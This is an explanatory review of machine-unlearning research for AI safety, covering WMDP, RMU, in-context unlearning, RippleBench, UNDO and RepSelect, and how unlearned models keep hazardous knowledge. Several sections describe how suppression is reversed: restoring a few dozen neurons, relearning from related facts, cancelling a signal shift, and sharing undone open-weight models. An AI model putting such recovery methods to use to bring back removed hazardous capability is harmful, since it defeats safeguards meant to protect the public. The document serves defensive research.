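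The kind of knowledge probably matters too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, such as which mutations let a flu virus spread between mammals. They contrast this with general tendencies like toxicity, which other teams had failed to filter out reliably. Hacking is somewhere in between, because it requires some specialized tricks but also a good understanding of how programs work and fail. Moonshot kept its general coding tasks, and a model that is very good at finding bugs may work out much of the rest for itself. This is the sort of latent information Cooper and colleagues have in mind.

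The two tests also measure different things. According to Maier, Moonshot gave the model the source code of the vulnerable program and a short hint, and allowed three attempts. This is closer to the test with abstracts in the prompt than to the test of what the filtered biology models remembered. Those models also did well when given the abstracts. Questions about hacking techniques, with no code provided, might have shown a bigger drop.

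Size may also matter. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the biology models, and a larger model may infer more from the data that remains. The two cases differ in too many ways to show which explanation matters most. A better experiment would filter out cyberattack material from the start of training, then test the model with and without access to the relevant code.

### Unlearning through the prompt

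The prompt-based method that did badly on the invented authors was meant for a different purpose. Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju designed it in *In-Context Unlearning* (2023) to handle deletion requests for language models that are too large to keep updating, or that a company can reach only through another firm's interface. It uses in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

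Suppose a company has fine-tuned a model to rate people from their financial details, and Alice, whom the training data rates "positive", asks to be deleted. The company builds a prompt in three parts:

1. Alice's record, with the rating changed at random to a different one, such as "neutral".
2. Several other records with their correct ratings, usually between two and six.
3. The new record that the model is supposed to rate.

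The wrong rating makes the model less confident about Alice's original rating, ideally by just enough to match a model that had never seen her record. The correct examples keep the model from overcorrecting. With only two correct examples, the model still overcorrected, and an auditor could detect the forgotten example more easily than if the company had done nothing.

To evaluate the method, the team devised a membership inference test called LiRA-Forget, which is closely related to U-LiRA. They fine-tuned ten models on random samples of the data, half of which included the forget set. They used the special prompts on the models that had seen the forget set, then compared those models' confidence on the forgotten examples with that of the models that had not. The score is the share of unlearned examples the test correctly identifies when its false alarm rate is limited to 1%. A lower score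 means better unlearning, and guessing would score 1%.

On Bloom, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the method beat gradient ascent in 14 of 16 comparisons across four datasets. Two control experiments suggest that it works for the intended reason. It did worse when the prompt kept the correct label on the example to be forgotten, and when the prompt mislabelled a random example instead.

The method could greatly reduce the model's accuracy. On a question-answering dataset, with ten examples to forget, the test's score fell from 2.47% to 1.40%, but accuracy also fell from 72.2% to 60.3%. With five examples, the score fell from 2.41% to 1.83% and accuracy from 72.0% to 68.7%. Even before unlearning, the scores were not far above 1%, so the method had little trace of the forget set to hide. The team tried at most 20 deletions at a time. Every deletion makes the prompt longer, and a larger model,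 Llama-2, took 1.64 seconds to answer with 20 deletions, compared with 0.42 seconds with one.

Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that their method, in-context unlearning, "reliably removes the influence of training points on the model". By the later distinction, this is suppression. Cooper and colleagues classify developer-written instructions in the prompt as suppression, and in-context unlearning likewise changes the model's input, not the model itself. If someone leaves out the prompt, the model treats Alice exactly as it did before. The company must also keep Alice's record and include it in every prompt, even though she asked for it to be deleted. The team acknowledges that an attacker might be able to steal the prompt.

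*Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) is harsher, objecting that the method produces incorrect outputs, which "does not constitute true forgetting". This is a little unfair, because the method aims to reproduce the confidence of a retrained model, so a wrong answer that such a model would not give counts as a failure. The team also offers the method as a patch until the company can update the model or deploy a retrained one. Suppression is reasonable for that purpose, and it fits Neel's remark to Axios that some uses need less than complete deletion.

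It would be much less suitable for hazardous knowledge. The developer would have to put examples of the dangerous material into the prompt, and anyone running an open-weight model could leave the prompt out.

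## Do WMDP and RMU show that hazardous knowledge can be unlearned?

The best-known attempt to unlearn hazardous knowledge used a method called RMU and a multiple-choice benchmark called WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). Neel's only known connection to WMDP is the paper he wrote with Cooper and colleagues, which treats it as a test of suppression. He is not known to have commented publicly on WMDP or RMU, so any judgment of them by the standards in his papers is an inference, not his stated view.

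### What WMDP measures

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 3,668 questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Public questions about how to build weapons would help people build them, so the experts who wrote the benchmark asked about precursors to the dangerous knowledge, components of it and neighbouring topics. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question, and the team removed any that seemed too sensitive.

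Each WMDP question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. They don't claim that a model with a high score could help one, since it may know the facts and still be unable to combine them into a working plan.

They also kept 122 of the rejected biology questions as a private test. A model's accuracy on these was close to its accuracy on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. The public questions therefore seem to be a fair stand-in for more dangerous ones, at least when both are multiple-choice.

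### How RMU works

RMU stands for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. It changes a model's activations, which are the numbers that each layer computes as the model reads. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model, fine-tunes another copy, and picks a random direction u that stays the same throughout. Training then reduces two losses:

forget loss = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t of hazardous text

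retain loss = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the tokens t of ordinary text

Here h(t) is the activation at one chosen layer of the model in training, h₀(t) is the frozen copy's activation at the same layer, and c sets the length of the target vector. The total loss is the forget loss plus α times the retain loss, where α sets the weight on preserving everything else. The forget loss pushes the activations for all hazardous text towards the same large, meaningless vector, which the later layers can't process properly. The retain loss keeps the activations on ordinary text where they were, and training needs to change only three layers.

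The team took the hazardous text from the biology papers behind the WMDP questions and from cybersecurity documents on GitHub, and the ordinary text from Wikipedia. RMU never trains on the questions, so a lower score means the effect has spread beyond the exact training text. The team did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model.

These are the scores in percent, with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as the measure of general knowledge:

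| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 |
| Zephyr-7B after SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 51.2 |
| Zephyr-7B after RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 |
| Yi-34B after RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 | 52.0 | 68.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B after RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 67.1 |

Assuming a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, RMU reduced the share of biology answers Zephyr knew from about 52% to about 8%. SCRUB removed much less of this knowledge and nearly destroyed the model's ability to hold a conversation, which RMU barely affected. But RMU sharply lowered accuracy on the MMLU subjects closest to the hazardous material, virology and computer security, which include a lot of introductory knowledge that nobody wanted to remove.

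### Why a score near chance is weak evidence of deletion

For WMDP, the retrained model would have learned ordinary biology but never read the hazardous text. It might well score above 25%, because it could rule out some wrong answers. The right score is therefore unknown, which is the missing-targets problem again, and a method that pushes the score down to 25% may have lowered it too far. Li and colleagues compared RMU with other unlearning methods, not with a retrained model.

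RMU's target is a random vector, not the retrained model. The unlearned Yi-34B produced gibberish when the team tried to force hazardous answers out of it. A model that had never been trained on the subject would more likely write a fluent answer that was vague or wrong. RMU would therefore probably score poorly on an audit like KLoM, which compares outputs with those of retrained models.

Li and colleagues had two reasons to think that the knowledge was gone. First, linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read the right answer from the activations, did only slightly better than chance. But RMU scrambles the activations on hazardous questions, which are the ones the probes read, so the probes could fail even if the knowledge were intact elsewhere in the model. Second, an automated search for prompts that would extract an answer succeeded within 50 steps on the original Yi-34B and failed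 after 2,500 on the unlearned version, but the team tried it on only one question from each subject. They acknowledge that, since RMU changes only three layers, "RMU perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

### Looking for the answers inside the model

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, looked inside models that other researchers had trained to forget WMDP's cybersecurity material. They conclude that most of the methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it". Both list Anthropic as their affiliation, and Shone did the work in its fellowship programme.

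The detailed results are in a Chinese-language news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). The researchers tested 23 unlearned models on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in two ways. In the usual test, the model chooses A, B, C or D, and some of the models scored close to 25%. The other test removes the letters and compares the probabilities the model gives to the text of each answer. On this test, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first for most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

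This test also lacks a baseline, because a retrained model would rank some right answers first too. The evidence from inside the models is stronger. Each has about 460,000 neurons, and in several of them, restoring a few dozen neurons to their earlier state put some of the suppressed answers back in first place. In a companion study of 18 facts, the researchers had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to delete 15 of the facts. A few dozen neurons are therefore unlikely to have held all the answers that came back, so most of that knowledge must have been elsewhere in the model all along.

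The methods hid the answers in two ways. Some made hazardous text a trigger that disrupts the model's internal computation, as RMU's forget loss is also designed to do. This group included the methods that looked most successful on the usual test. With others, including gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, the model seemed to compute the answer about halfway through its layers and suppress it just before the output.

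The probability test can miss hidden knowledge too. Models unlearned with K-FADE and CUT ranked the right answer first only 32% to 47% of the time. When the researchers cancelled a single shift in the models' internal signals, this rose to between 72% and 84%. The nine models that did better on the probability test may have lost the knowledge, or it may only be better hidden.

凤凰网 also describes an earlier experiment by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, from October 2024, that reached a similar conclusion without looking at neurons. They retrained unlearned models on some of the deleted facts, then tested them on other deleted facts that nobody could infer from the first set. Accuracy on the second set recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning, which should not have happened if unlearning had removed those facts.

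### Damage to nearby knowledge

Unlearning can damage harmless knowledge while leaving hazardous knowledge in place. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues, 2025) measured how far this damage spreads. Neel is not an author of *RippleBench*, but he worked with Rinberg on Datamodel Matching.

The team started with the topics of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. For each topic, a search system ranked the 1,000 most closely related Wikipedia articles. Language models then extracted facts from a sample of these articles and turned them into 352,961 multiple-choice questions on 70,706 topics. For the influenza B virus, the ten closest articles include other kinds of flu. Rhinoviruses appear between 50th and 100th, and herd immunity between 250th and 500th. Most articles after that are unrelated to the virus.

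Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods, including RMU, on Llama-3-8B. All eight reduced accuracy most on the topics closest to the target. Accuracy generally recovered with distance, but some of the loss remained beyond the 50th-closest article. Two methods lowered accuracy by more than 25% on the closest topics and did lasting damage to distant ones. Methods that reduced accuracy more near the target generally also did more damage further away.

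The models also did much better on questions about the closest Wikipedia articles than on WMDP. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that "WMDP metrics overstate forgetting". That is probably right, but this comparison exaggerates the problem. The new questions may be easier, because a language model wrote them from Wikipedia, while experts wrote WMDP to test specialized knowledge. A developer might also be happy for a model to know what Wikipedia says about anthrax.

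It is also hard to say how much loss is too much. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately avoid defining an ideal result. Neel's usual standard would suggest that the ideal is to lose only what a model retrained without the hazardous text would lose. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained could roughly approximate that baseline, since most of the hazardous biology text was filtered out of their training data.

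### Copying a model that never learned

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model to give exactly the outputs of a retrained model is enough for unlearning. A developer who knew those outputs would have completely solved the missing-targets problem.

They used Korean as a harmless substitute for a dangerous ability. They trained a small language model, with 100 million parameters, on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They trained a second model on only the English, to serve as the retrained model. They then fine-tuned the first model until its outputs in both languages nearly matched the second model's. They also trained a third model, starting from random parameters, to copy the second model's outputs.

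All three models now behaved nearly the same way. The team then trained each on Korean for 500 steps, at several learning rates, and recorded the fastest recovery. The model that had once known Korean relearned it quickly. The fresh copy learned it about as slowly as the model that had never seen Korean. A second experiment, meant to remove multiplication and division, had the same result.

This is a serious problem for anyone who judges deletion by matching outputs. KLoM only compares outputs, so it would have found little difference between the two copies before the Korean lessons. Datamodel Matching has a similar weakness, since it fine-tunes the existing model towards predicted outputs. This too is an inference, because Lee and colleagues tested neither method and an image classifier may behave differently from a small language model. Even so, a perfect KLoM score would not be good evidence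 that a model is safe to publish.

The definition in *Descent-to-Delete* is stricter because it applies to the parameters themselves. If nobody can distinguish the published parameters from those of a retrained model, further training can't reveal a difference either, because that difference would be a way to distinguish them. The guarantee therefore covers relearning. However, it is available only for convex models, and the audits that Neel and his co-authors designed for neural networks test something weaker. Matching outputs may still be enough for a company that lets customers see only its model's answers.

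The fresh copy also suggests a remedy. Lee and colleagues applied an ordinary unlearning method to a model, then trained a new model from scratch to copy the result. This is distillation, which many developers already use to make cheaper versions of their models. The new models relearned the lost ability much more slowly than the ones they copied, and sometimes almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The results were worse when the initial unlearning had gone badly. In the arithmetic experiment, for example, RMU left a model that got only 62% of addition and subtraction problems right, although it was supposed to keep those skills, and the copy of this model resisted relearning less than the other copies did.

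Training a new model takes a lot of computation, so the team also tried a compromise called UNDO. It shrinks the unlearned model's parameters, adds random noise to them, and then repairs the damage by distillation. More damage makes the old ability harder to recover but takes more computation to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the computation. It also made unlearning more robust on WMDP. Saving 20% to 40% of the computation is a small gain for a developer who has ruled out retraining, but one who was going to distil the model anyway may need little extra computation.

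### Making the edit harder to reverse

In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) think that unlearning is easy to reverse because most methods change the wrong part of the model. They took a model's activations on hazardous biology text and separated them into directions, ranked by how much the activations vary along each one. The top directions mostly carried common words and broad terms like "virus", which the model also needs for harmless text. Lower-ranked directions carried more specialized content.

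Within the directions the team analysed, 33% to 41% of the changes made by the usual methods fall in the top 50. Further training on hazardous text put 34% of its changes in those same directions, so it could easily undo the unlearning. RepSelect reduces the top directions before it updates the model, and only about 6% of its changes fall there. This should also damage general knowledge less.

The team tested RepSelect on three models and five datasets, including WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material. They let each method disrupt the model's handling of ordinary text by the same small amount. Then they retrained each model on related hazardous material for ten passes and measured the probability it gave to the right answers on separate questions. RepSelect lowered this probability 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five other methods, including RMU. General knowledge stayed within 1%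 to 2% of the original.

This is a better test than asking for the letter of a multiple-choice answer, and the improvement looks real, but the ratios exaggerate it. The limit on disruption was so strict that no rival method achieved meaningful unlearning on the biology material even before the attack, so a drop 40 times larger than a rival's may still be small. The attack on the biology models also used only 282 texts, while O'Brien and colleagues attacked theirs with 24,453 documents. The team measured the drop from the original model, so the ratios don't show how close RepSelect comes to a model that never read the material.

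### Is partial suppression still useful?

Li and colleagues designed RMU mainly for companies that run their own models and let people use them over the internet, and never presented it as a complete defence. These users can't restore neurons, and the company can apply unlearning just before it deploys a model, including one that a customer has fine-tuned. Approved researchers could still have access to the original model.

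In that setting, hiding knowledge may do a lot of good. An attacker has to find a prompt that works and then judge whether the answer is true. This is hardest for people with the least expertise, whom a knowledgeable model would also help most. None of these studies measures how much harder misuse becomes in practice, because they score answers to questions rather than attempts to do harm.

The argument is weaker for open-weight models. One skilled person could reverse the suppression and share the resulting model, which everyone else could then use with almost no effort. Li and colleagues say that their work does not address relearning in open models. Methods such as RepSelect and UNDO matter most here, because a developer can't fix a model after people have downloaded it.

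Even irreversible unlearning would leave the problem of dual-use knowledge that Cooper and colleagues describe. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), Barez and colleagues likewise warn that removing harmless information that a model could combine to cause harm might seriously affect beneficial uses. RepSelect spares the knowledge that hazardous and harmless text share, which is good for biology students but also leaves a capable model with much of what it would need to work out what was removed.
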